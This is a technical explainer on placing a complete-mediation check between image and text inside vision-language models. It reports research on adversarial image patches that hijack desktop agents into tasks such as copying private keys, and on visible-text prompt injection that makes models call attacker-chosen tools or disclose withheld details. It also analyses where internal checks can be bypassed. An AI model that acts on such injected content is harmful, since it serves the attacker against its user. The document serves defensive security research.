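# Complete Mediation of Information Flow Inside Multimodal AI Models

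## Background: how images enter a language model, and what a reference monitor is

Complete mediation is the computer security rule that every access to a protected resource must pass a check, with no path around it. Security engineers wrote the rule for operating systems in the 1970s. It could now also be tried on vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, and sometimes images. Developers use VLMs to build agents, which give the model a screenshot and the user's request, then turn its output into clicks and typed commands. Anyone who can put an image on a page the agent visits can therefore feed pixels to the model, and a suitable image can redirect what the agent does next. Complete mediation suggests adding a check everywhere information from the image reaches the computation on the text. Whether this is feasible depends on how an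 image passes through the network and what conditions a check must meet.

### From screenshot to image tokens

The software around the model cuts a screenshot into square patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a documentation page for its Claude models, each patch of 28 by 28 pixels counts as one image token. On Claude 4.7 and later models, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens. The last column and the last row extend 12 pixels beyond the picture, and the software fills the gap with empty padding, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains. On the company's other models, the screenshot is over the size limit, so the software shrinks it to 1456 by 819 pixels before cutting it into patches. In both cases, the network works on a processed copy of the screenshot.

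Anthropic does not publish Claude's architecture, so this paragraph describes Qwen3-VL, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Qwen3-VL follows the typical VLM design, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as a vision encoder followed by a projector and then a language model. A *preprocessor config* file for Qwen3-VL sets the patch size at 16 by 16 pixels. The vision encoder, a network trained to turn pictures into features, converts each patch into a vector. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. The connector (papers call it a projector or merger) then converts these vectors to the width that the language model uses. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2-by-2 group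 of features into one vector. That vector is an image token, which in Qwen3-VL represents 32 by 32 pixels.

Some models compress images more heavily. Google's Gemma 3 splits an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The older LLaVA-1.5 keeps one token for each of its 576 patches, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Compression discards detail, but it isn't a security check, because an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel changes each image token and adjust the pixels accordingly.

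The language model receives image tokens and text tokens in a single sequence. Special tokens usually mark where the image starts and ends; *GroundAnything* (2026), which describes a VLM for locating objects in images, lists a separate vocabulary entry for each. In that model, the vision encoder has about 401 million parameters, the connector about 27 million, and the whole model about 4.8 billion. Image and text tokens reach the language model as vectors of the same width, but text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, while an image token can take any value that some picture produces.

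Image information can also enter a language model above the input. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, a design known as DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry point decides the answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the altered version to only one entry point, and asked the model for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entry points carried the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In two Qwen3-VL models, the input alone changed 65 to 74% of the answers and the later entry points alone changed none. A designer who guarded only the input sequence would therefore have left the deciding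 entry point of the original DeepStack model open. The designer could not have known this from the architecture, because models built on the same plan differed in which entry point decided the answer.

### How information moves between positions

The language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. The stream starts as the token's own vector. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed.

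A layer has two parts. In the attention part, each position i computes a query vector qᵢ, and each position j supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The match between query and key gives a score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores of position i into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, passes it through a further linear map and adds the result to the stream at position i. When researchers speak of one position reading another, this is the operation they mean. Each layer carries it out many times in parallel, in separate attention heads. The feed-forward part then applies the same network to the stream at each position alone. Attention is therefore the only part of a standard layer in which information crosses from one position to another.

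Language models produce text from left to right, and a causal mask stops each position from reading later ones. When position j comes after position i, the model sets i's attention score for j to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. If the screenshot comes before the user's question, the image positions cannot read the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. The question's positions and each token of the reply can read every image position in every layer.

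They can also pick up image content indirectly. Once layer 5 has copied something from an image position into the stream of a word in the question, layer 6 can copy it from that word to any later one without reading the image positions again. The token that marks the end of the image can relay image content in the same way.

### Two attacks through the picture

In visual prompt injection, the attacker places instructions or misleading interface elements in the model's visual input so that the model acts for the attacker. In an adversarial image, the attacker has optimised the pixels, usually using a model's weights, until the model produces the output the attacker wants. The image need not contain anything a person could read as an instruction.

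Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested adversarial images on agents that operate a desktop computer. They used five openly available models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and attacked each with patches trained on that same model. Each patch was 700 by 500 pixels, and every pixel stayed within about 32 of 256 brightness levels of a starting picture. They put the patch in a fixed place on web pages they controlled, which the agent came across while doing a harmless task, such as recording the machine's Python version. Fifteen malicious goals, two pages and four harmless tasks made 120 cases per model, or 600 in all.

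The researchers counted success at three stages:

| Stage | What counts as success | Cases out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The output contains the attacker's whole target string | 507 (84.5%) |
| Action parser | The code that turns output into actions recognises the target action | 282 (47.0%) |
| End to end | The machine ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a private key copied | 122 (20.3%) |

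Little of the drop between the first row and the last seems to come from the models resisting the attack. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target string in all 120 of its cases but never reached the attacker's end state, largely because its output did not parse or its clicks landed in the wrong place. The drop probably also reflects a difference in test conditions, since Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as an offline test, while the later stages ran on live pages, where rendering and compression disturb the patch. The relevant figure for judging what an image can do inside the network is 84.5%.

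The attack is still brittle. One patch produced the target string in 11 of 12 trials at its trained position, but in none of 96 trials across eight shifted positions. Also, each harmless task already required opening a terminal, which brought the agent closer to running a malicious command.

Visual prompt injection requires less access to the model. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no access to the model's weights and can only submit images and read the replies. The user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document to which the attacker has added one line of visible text. Earlier attacks of this type tried to make the model abandon the user's task. Here the added line specifies how the reply should begin, so the model can still answer the user's question. An automated search rewords the line based on the replies, with a budget of about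 1,600 queries per image.

The team tested six models on two scenarios of 100 document questions each. In the first, the user's question gave no reason to call a tool, and the attack succeeded only if the model called the exact tool the attacker had picked, with the exact arguments. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 85 to 100% with the three open-weight models. In 82 to 100% of cases in the second scenario, the models disclosed a private detail they had been instructed to withhold. All three commercial vendors have since released newer models, for which these rates may not hold.

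Chen and colleagues also tested older methods for comparison. Two of these optimise an image on openly available models and then use it against the target, but neither produced the attacker's output on any of the six targets. A third had a success rate of 10% at best. These results suggest that an attack using an adversarial image needs the target model's weights, or something very close to them, while an attack using visible text does not.

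A filter that looks for readable instructions would miss the *AgentHijack* patch, and a filter tuned to odd pixel patterns would probably miss a line of clean type. But both attacks must pass through the image positions, because in a VLM of this design a picture can influence the text only through them. This is the appeal of a check inside the network over one on the screenshot beforehand or on the action afterwards.

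### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) developed the idea of a check that nothing can bypass. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It took the main threat to be a malicious user with legitimate access who can write and run programs, and a barrier around the machine does not stop such a user.

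Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject, such as a user or program, to access an object, such as a file or device. It checks each attempt against a table called the access matrix, which has a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do with that object, for instance read it or write to it.

The mechanism that carries out the comparison must meet three requirements. First, it must always be invoked. Anderson points out that if designers exempt some programs from it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. Second, it must be tamper-proof, because a check that a subject can alter offers no protection. Third, it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured"; otherwise nobody can know that it works in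 every case and that every access goes through it. Hiring people to attack the system does not provide this assurance, because, according to Anderson, the system's security is still unknown if they fail to break in.

Opening a file shows how the parts work together. A program cannot access the disk directly, because the hardware confines it to its own area of memory, so it has to send a request to the operating system. The operating system identifies the user the program is running for, checks whether that user may read the file, and grants or refuses the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) pictures such an arrangement as a wall around the object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard can protect the object only if the wall has no other openings.

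Anderson described a real example of such a gap. The hardware of a Honeywell computer confined user programs properly, but those programs relied on the supervisor program for input and output, including reading files, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement switched off. The supervisor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify at the time, so it could not be relied on as the check itself.

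Saltzer and Schroeder called the first of Anderson's requirements complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also said designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. Many operating systems take this shortcut with files by checking permission when a program opens the file but not at each later read. If the owner withdraws permission in the meantime, the program can keep reading. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no painless solution, since cutting a user off in the middle of work can also do damage.

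An operating system separates programs from files by design, so a program must request access to a file, and the system can refuse. A VLM has no such request. In every layer, the positions of the question and the reply read the image positions and one another. But the causal mask shows that a network can block a read completely, because an attention weight of exactly zero lets nothing through, whatever the input. Could a check of the kind Anderson described be placed between image and text inside the network?

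## What complete mediation would mean inside a transformer

To put Anderson's check inside a VLM, a designer must first decide what its terms refer to there. In the closest mapping, a subject is a text position that reads, an object is the keys and values at an image position, an access is one attention read by one head in one layer, and authority is a statement of what the image may influence. None of the four terms fits exactly, and the mismatches limit what a check can do.

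### Subjects, objects, accesses and authority

The concept of a subject carries over best to a transformer, at least at the input. The serving software lays out the sequence, so it can identify which positions hold the user's words and which hold the image, and nothing in the image can change that. This looks like the foolproof identification of sources that Saltzer and Schroeder asked for, but it holds only until one position first reads another. After that, text positions can pass image content on to later positions, which receive it from a source labelled as text. Nearly every position in a transformer is therefore both a subject and an object. Anderson's study allows for this, since its list of objects includes subjects that other subjects can access.

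The object is less stable than a file, which keeps its contents until some program writes to it. Each layer recomputes the keys and values at an image position from the residual stream, and if a system prompt comes before the image, they also contain information from the prompt. A screenshot also doesn't split into the mutually exclusive, uniformly protected partitions that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed for stored information. The button the user wants clicked and the attacker's line of text can fall in the same patch, and the vision encoder mixes the patches before the language model receives them.

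The object has to include the keys as well as the values. Suppose a check deleted an image token's value but left its key in place, and a text position could read only that token and one earlier word with a score of 0. If the image token's score is also 0, softmax gives the word a weight of 0.5. If the attacker's picture raises the image token's score to 2, the word's weight falls to 0.12, even though no value has crossed from the image. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes a similar leak in ordinary programs and calls it implicit flow. After the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", the value of b can reveal something about a even when the assignment never runs.

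Accesses are harder to control than in an operating system, because softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight. Every text position therefore reads every image token that the mask leaves visible, in every head of every layer, whether or not the read is useful. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite approach, fail-safe defaults, in which a system denies all access except what it explicitly permits. They warned that a mechanism listing what to refuse tends to fail by allowing access, and that such a failure may go unnoticed in normal use. An attention mask that lists forbidden reads has this weakness, because it allows any read the designer forgets to list.

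Complete mediation must also cover chains of reads. Denning criticized most access controls of the 1970s for governing immediate access while ignoring the indirect paths that a series of permitted accesses can create. In Denning's model, information flows from A to B whenever A affects the value of B. Rules that allow flows from A to B and from B to C must also allow a flow from A to C, or they are inconsistent. Forbidding the reply to read the image directly is therefore not enough if the end-of-image token can still relay the image's content.

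Authority is the hardest term to translate. A cell in Anderson's access matrix grants a right such as reading or writing. A user who shows an agent an invoice wants the image to supply the total but not to determine which tool the agent calls, and both kinds of influence travel through the same reads. Saltzer and Schroeder described such rules as "putting strings on information", meaning control over what a reader does with information after receiving it. In 1975 they reported that few systems had such rules and that their mechanisms were incomplete. Authority can also change during a conversation, as when a user asks for a summary of a page and then asks the agent to act on it. The serving software usually stores an image's keys and values and reuses them for later tokens, so a check made only when the image arrives is the kind of remembered decision that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

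### Structural cuts and learned bottlenecks

Because one flow can feed into another, a designer has to reason about whole paths. It helps to draw the network as a graph, with one node for each position's stream before the first layer and another after each layer. Arrows lead from each node to the next node at the same position, because the stream carries over, and to the next-layer nodes of all later positions that the mask allows to read it. In a standard transformer, an image can influence a text position only along these arrows.

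A structural cut is a set of nodes outside the text positions such that every path from the image to a text position passes through at least one of them. If the values at those nodes, the text and the number of image tokens all stay the same, then for any weights and any picture, changing the picture cannot alter anything at the text positions. The definition excludes text positions because otherwise the final state that produces the reply would count as a cut, and checking that state amounts to checking the output.

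A learned bottleneck is a set of nodes that carries most of the image's effect in one trained model on the tested inputs, although paths around it remain open. It depends on the weights and inputs, whereas a structural cut depends only on how the nodes are connected.

A toy network shows the difference. It has two layers and four positions, in this order: two image positions, I₁ and I₂, a gate position, G, and a text position, T. Under a causal mask, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Each path from the image to T's final state passes through one intermediate node, which is a position's state after layer 1. There are four possible intermediate nodes for paths from I₁ and three for paths from I₂.

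| Path | Passes the gate? | Read by T that the path needs |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ → I₁ → T | No | I₁ in layer 2 |
| I₁ → I₂ → T | No | I₂ in layer 2 |
| I₁ → G → T | Yes | G in layer 2 |
| I₁ → T → T | No | I₁ in layer 1 |
| I₂ → I₂ → T | No | I₂ in layer 2 |
| I₂ → G → T | Yes | G in layer 2 |
| I₂ → T → T | No | I₂ in layer 1 |

Only two of the seven paths pass through the gate G, so blocking it leaves five open. Training might still send nearly everything through G, which would make it a learned bottleneck. To make it a structural cut, the designer has to stop T from reading I₁ and I₂ in both layers, which leaves only the two paths through G. Stopping these reads in layer 1 alone would leave three paths around it.

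This kind of gate has two drawbacks. A model that has learned to rely on direct reads may work badly without them, as LLaVA does. The gate also comes before the question, as the image does, so a check there can't take the user's request into account unless the designer supplies it another way.

Real networks have too many paths to test one by one. With n image tokens, one gate, one text position and L layers, the number of paths is C(n + L + 1, L) − (L + 1), where C is the binomial coefficient. This gives seven for the toy network. For Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, and an image of 1,024 tokens, it gives more than 10⁶⁷, counting only paths that start at the input. About 97% of these paths avoid the gate, but that percentage doesn't measure how much information they carry. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) found that Chameleon, a model trained from scratch to generate both images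 and text, relies mainly on the end-of-image token when it describes a picture.

### Where the cut lies in four designs

Where the smallest structural cut lies depends on how a model's designers join vision to language.

| Design | Examples | Smallest structural cut |
|---|---|---|
| One projection at the input | LLaVA, Phi-4-multimodal, InternVL3.5 | All image tokens, as they leave the connector |
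| Features added at several layers | Qwen3-VL, the original DeepStack model | All image tokens, plus the features at every later entry point |
| Separate cross-attention layers | Flamingo | The 64 visual tokens made from each image |
| Attention mixed with recurrent layers | Qwen3.5-4B | All image tokens, as they leave the connector |

*Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) classes Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5 as single-stage models because all their image tokens enter at the input layer. In the first layer of such a model, each text position after the image attends directly to every image token, so even the smallest cut has to contain all the image tokens, of which LLaVA-1.5 has 576. A single position, such as the end-of-image token, can be a structural cut only if the designer also masks this direct attention.

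*DeepStack* (2024) introduced several entry points so that the model could take in more visual detail without a longer sequence. According to Du and colleagues, each of the three later entries in Qwen3-VL has as many tokens as the input, so the cut is four times as large as the set of input tokens. The original DeepStack model has five entries of 576 tokens for a square photograph, or 2,880 vectors, and IBM's Granite Vision has eight entries. A filter on the input tokens would miss the later entries, but a mask that stops text positions from attending to image positions in every layer would cover them, because their features arrive at those same image positions.

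*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps images out of the text sequence. Its Perceiver Resampler turns each image or video into 64 visual tokens, which text positions read through new cross-attention layers placed between the blocks of a frozen language model. Every cross-attention layer receives the same 64 tokens, so a single check on them would cover every path from the image into the language model. Each new layer also multiplies its output by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. When α is zero in every layer, the model's output is exactly that of the text-only model. This factor can therefore block all visual information, but training sets α once for all images, so it can't admit one image and block another.

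Flamingo also illustrates Denning's point. Its mask lets each text token attend directly to only the most recent image. Alayrac and colleagues note that the token still depends on all earlier images, because text positions attend to one another in the language model's own layers. Relying on this mask to isolate a hostile image would leave that indirect path open.

Hybrid models add a channel that an attention mask doesn't cover. The VLM in *MemJev* (2026), which chooses actions using a memory of past video frames, has 32 layers. Eight use ordinary attention, and the other 24 are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in those layers keeps a matrix M, which it updates at every token i:

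M̄ = αᵢMᵢ₋₁

Mᵢ = M̄ + βᵢkᵢ(vᵢ − M̄ᵀkᵢ)ᵀ

The first line multiplies the old memory by a factor αᵢ between 0 and 1. The second line looks up what the memory currently returns for the key kᵢ and corrects that result towards the value vᵢ, with strength βᵢ. A later token reads the memory by multiplying it by a query. By then the image and any earlier text are mixed in the same matrix, so there is no separate read of an image position to mask. Across the 24 layers, the matrices hold about 12.6 million numbers.

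The smallest cut in a hybrid is still the set of image tokens at the connector, which is only 64 vectors for a 256-by-256-pixel frame in *MemJev*. A cut further in has to cover both the recurrent channel and the attention channel. *Just MLPs* (2026) blocked each one separately in a hybrid model. It blocked the recurrent channel by resetting the memory after the image to its value from before the image, and the attention channel by stopping text from reading the image's keys and values. It found that the useful visual information was concentrated in a few of the full-attention layers. Those layers are therefore a learned bottleneck, but the recurrent channel remains open.

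### Why an ablation can't establish a cut

Researchers usually trace these paths with ablation experiments, which remove or block part of a network and measure the effect. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout, which blocks reads between chosen positions in chosen layers in the same way that the causal mask blocks reads. They then recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. A large fall shows that the blocked reads mattered for those questions. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the path may be closed, it may be open but unused, or another path may have carried the same information.

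Even if blocking one token cut a model's score to zero, that would show only that the model hadn't used the other paths for that task. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a native multimodal model with its end-of-image token masked, its scores with the token blocked rose back towards normal. The architecture already contained the other paths, and the model learned to use them during fine-tuning.

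A path can also open without any retraining. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the later entries had more influence when the main input was removed or blurred. This is one of the two Qwen3-VL models whose later entries changed no answers in Du and colleagues' recolouring test. Setting those entries to zero also lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on a set of questions about objects' attributes. That small drop understated what they could contribute, because when the researchers zeroed the main input instead, the later entries alone supported 67.6% accuracy, against 43.2% with both zeroed. In another test, the model had to name the direction of stripes while the later entries carried the wrong direction. These entries switched 20% of the answers when the main input was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. When the later entries carried the correct direction, the model answered every question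 correctly with both sharp and blurred input, so an accuracy test would not have revealed their increased influence.

Du and colleagues fed different pictures to different entries. An attacker normally supplies one picture, from which the model computes every entry, so this experiment isn't yet an attack. An attacker with the weights could search for pixels that make the entries diverge, but Du and colleagues didn't test whether that works.

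Whether a path looks vital or dispensable in an ablation also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed information. When Du and colleagues replaced Granite Vision's main input with zeros, accuracy fell from 73% to 12%. When they used the average features of 48 other images, it stayed at 70%. The original DeepStack model showed the reverse pattern, keeping 76% with zeros and 29% with the average.

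An ablation estimates an average effect over a sample of inputs, usually ordinary photographs and questions. The claim that a path is structurally cut has to hold for every input, because an attacker needs only one exception. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in 1975 that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted access paths, because normal users don't try them. They recommended inspecting the mechanism line by line, which requires it to be small and simple.

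To establish complete mediation in a transformer, an engineer has to list every operation that moves information between positions and show that each path from the image crosses the cut. The list is short if attention is the only such operation. Russinovich (2026) points out in *What the Model Cannot See* that this isn't true of hybrid models, so the engineer has to check the list against each model's code.

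## The end-of-image token and other routes from image to text

A check inside a VLM would be easiest to build if all the image information passed through one point. In some models, nearly all of it passes through the end-of-image token, [EOI]. Serra and colleagues measured how much models depend on this token.

Serra and colleagues compared six model families. Chameleon and Emu3 are native multimodal models, which learn from scratch to generate both text and images. The other four build on an existing language model: LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus and VILA-U also generate images. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generating version to do both. Their Emu3 results therefore describe a model they partly trained themselves.

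### What the end-of-image token carries

The researchers first showed the models 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by the words "This animal is a", and recorded how the text positions divided their attention among the image positions. In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6. In Emu3, it received more than 30 to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10 to 20% up to layer 13 and under 10% after that.

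In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received 66 to 86% of the attention but held almost no information about which animal the photograph showed. To measure this, the researchers took the vector at a given position for each photograph, found the 30 photographs with the most similar vectors, and calculated the share that showed the same kind of animal. For the end-of-image token, this share rose above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, while for the last image token it stayed near zero. LLaVA showed the reverse, with a share above 0.4 at the ordinary image tokens and below 0.1 at the end-of-image token in later layers.

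The team then used attention knockout on 2,000 examples per dataset, blocking text positions from reading either the end-of-image token or any image tokens. VQAv2 consists of questions about photographs, and MS-COCO and Flickr30k test captioning. The ImageNet column gives the same-animal share described above, measured at the model's output, so it is not a classification accuracy.

| Model | Text cannot read | VQAv2 | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
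|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | (nothing blocked) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | (nothing blocked) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA | (nothing blocked) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
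| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The captioning scores are more informative than the VQAv2 scores, because a model can guess many VQAv2 answers from the question alone. Pixtral still scored 0.37 on VQAv2 when its text positions could not read the image tokens, although its captioning scores fell to 0.01 or below. Some of Chameleon's remaining 0.25 on VQAv2 is probably guesswork too. Its captioning score of 0.04 suggests that very little of the information needed for a caption reached the text without going through the blocked token. The larger Chameleon-34B's captioning score on MS-COCO fell even further, from 0.47 to 0.01.

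Emu3, by contrast, kept about half of its MS-COCO score when text tokens could not attend to the end-of-image token, so a good deal of visual information must have reached the text by other routes. Serra and colleagues describe the fall as roughly 50% across tasks, but their figures range from 16% on VQAv2 to 55% on Flickr30k. On VQAv2, Emu3 lost more when text tokens could not attend to the image tokens than when they could not attend to the end-of-image token. Blocking the end-of-image token hardly affected LLaVA, and no score fell by more than 0.02 in Pixtral, Janus or VILA-U.

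Chameleon-7B may also have a second route from image to text, through the last image token. Serra and colleagues write that the end-of-image token is the only special token that plays a significant role. But when they blocked only the last image token, Chameleon-7B's score fell from 0.48 to 0.32 on MS-COCO and from 0.34 to 0.20 on Flickr30k. One explanation is that this token carries information useful for captions that a test for animal classes doesn't detect. Another is that blocking a token that receives most of the attention disrupts the computation, whatever the token contains. In Chameleon-34B, the same block lowered the MS-COCO score by only 0.01.

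Knockout measures what a model loses without the token. To find out what the token controls, the researchers used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a picture of one animal, such as a cheetah, and copied its end-of-image vector at one layer into a run on a picture of another, such as a bee-eater. At the best layers, this made the first animal more probable than the second in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The test is lenient, since the first animal did not have to be the model's top answer. Even so, anyone who can set this one vector can largely control what Chameleon identifies in the picture.

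### The ablation as a test of a forced gate

When the text positions cannot read the image tokens, the end-of-image token is the only remaining route from image to text. The same masking turns the gate in the seven-path example into a structural cut. Serra and colleagues ran this condition for comparison, but it also works as a rough test of a gate that a designer imposes on a finished model. That reading is inferred from their figures; they don't present it themselves.

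Read this way, the results for Chameleon-7B are encouraging. With the gate as the only route, it scored 0.40 on VQAv2 against 0.51 intact, 0.27 on MS-COCO against 0.48, and 0.17 on Flickr30k against 0.34. On ImageNet it scored 0.47 against 0.46, so the gate alone was enough to tell animals apart. Emu3 kept 74% of its score on VQAv2, 86% on MS-COCO, 72% on Flickr30k and 86% on ImageNet. LLaVA kept at most 10%, so a designer could not impose this gate on it without retraining.

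Emu3 did better on captions than Chameleon when image information could reach the text only through the end-of-image token, even though Emu3 depends less on that token. It kept 86% of its MS-COCO score under that restriction and 52% when only that token was blocked. These shares add up to more than 100%, which suggests that much of the same content travels by both routes. A single token can therefore carry most of what a task needs even when the content also reaches the text by other routes.

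A forced gate could reduce performance less than these figures suggest, because neither model was trained with the mask. In Chameleon-7B, blocking only the last image token caused about four-fifths of the loss that blocking all the image tokens caused on VQAv2 and on captions. A gate made of the last image token and the end-of-image token might therefore preserve much more performance, but Serra and colleagues did not test that pair. However, none of the four tasks resembles an agent's work with screenshots, such as finding small buttons and reading text, and written words may take a different route through the network.

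A real gate would also need a stricter block. Serra and colleagues describe their knockout as setting attention weights to zero. If a program does this after the softmax, the image tokens' keys still affect the remaining weights through normalization, which is an implicit flow. The gate must block the scores before the softmax, as the causal mask does.

The gate's state also changes from layer to layer. In each of Chameleon-7B's 32 layers, the end-of-image position attends to the image again while the text attends to the end-of-image position. The gate's vector holds no image information before the first layer, but its states after layers 1 to 31 can each pass new image information to the text in the following layer, so the structural cut consists of 31 vectors. A single check after layer 10 would miss whatever the text had already received from the gate in layers 2 to 10, and whatever the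 gate picks up from the image from layer 11 onwards.

The designer could reduce the cut to one vector with two more masks. The first would stop the text from attending to the gate until the checked layer is complete, and the second would stop the gate from attending to the image after that layer. All information from the image would then have to pass through that one vector to reach the text. The patching results give some reason to think this could work, because replacing the vector at a single layer switched the animal in most cases. But even at the best layer, the overlap between the patched model's output probabilities and those for the new image was 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3, where 1 would mean identical. Some of the original image's influence evidently reached the output another way.

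### How much fits through a narrow gate

Serra and colleagues call the token a narrow gate because it is a single position, but it can hold a lot of information. The following table compares the token's storage capacity with the size of some messages that might pass through it. The figure for text tokens comes from *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which puts one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 at 17 or 18 bits.

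| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One end-of-image vector in Chameleon-7B | 4,096 numbers × 16 bits | 65,536 |
| One picture as Chameleon receives it | 1,024 image tokens × 13 bits | 13,312 |
| A command of 20 text tokens | 20 × 18 bits | 360 |
| A six-digit invoice total | log₂ 1,000,000 | about 20 |
| A choice among 16 tools | log₂ 16 | 4 |

The 13 bits follow from Chameleon's image tokenizer, which picks each token from 8,192 codes. The gate vector's 65,536 bits could hold the whole picture almost five times over, or the command about 180 times over. These are upper limits, and later layers can surely recover much less from one vector, but even 1% of its capacity would be enough for the command.

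Reducing the gate's capacity would not solve the problem, because the attacker may need fewer bits than the user. In the invoice example, the user needs about 20 bits for the total, while an attacker choosing which of 16 tools the agent calls needs only 4. Any limit tight enough to stop the attacker would also block the total. A useful gate therefore has to filter information by what it is about.

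### Training can move the gate

Briefly fine-tuning a model with the end-of-image token masked can undo the concentration on that token. Serra and colleagues used 15,000 examples for both Chameleon-7B and Emu3, or about 117 updates of 128 examples each, and trained small added matrices instead of the full set of weights. When fine-tuned without the mask for comparison, the models still depended on the token.

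Ordinary fine-tuning may thus leave a learned bottleneck in place, while a short training run with a different objective removes it. A developer who relied on the bottleneck would have to measure it again after every update.

Serra and colleagues recommend spreading the flow from image to text across more tokens, because small manipulations of a single token can strongly influence the output. This is a good argument if the model has no check at the gate, since concentrating the flow then only creates a single point of failure. A designer of a gate would want the opposite, because concentrating the flow leaves less for an effective check to inspect.

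It isn't clear which models develop such a gate. Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: the model learns to generate images as well as text, it learns both from scratch, and its image tokenizer records low-level visual detail instead of meaning. Janus and VILA-U generate images but don't have a narrow gate, so the first cause can't be enough on its own. The other two are hard to separate because Chameleon and Emu3 share both.

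Research on more recent models hasn't resolved this. *PACE* (2026) examined models that process image patches without a separate vision encoder, which it also calls native. Its own 2-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, with all its image tokens, and 70.7 when the researchers discarded three-quarters of them partway through the network. Qwen3-VL fell from 78.4 to 69.1. Many image tokens in such models are therefore redundant in the later layers, but the remaining quarter is still far from a single gate. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that both interpret and generate images. They found that whether a newly taught name carries over between the two tasks depends on where it enters the shared computation. Their question was different, but the result also suggests that the type of image encoder matters.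 The developers of leading closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini have not published the models' internals, so outsiders can't tell whether those models have a narrow gate.

### Routes through the text

In models without a narrow gate, much of the image information reaches the answer through the words of the question. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues traced this route in four LLaVA models by blocking reads in nine neighbouring layers at a time, using six kinds of question about photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question from reading the image in roughly the first four layers cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Doing so around layer 10 caused a second fall, averaging about 21% for four of the six kinds of question. The first fall came mostly from blocking patches that didn't show the object the question was about, and the second from blocking patches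 that did. In the middle layers, the final position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, then read the resulting information from the question.

Blocking the final position from reading the image directly made almost no difference, so a check on those reads would have guarded a path that the model barely used. A check on the image tokens after the second stage would have come too late, because the question's positions already held what the model needed. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes a similar shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where information available only from the image declines with depth and information on the language side dominates the final layer.

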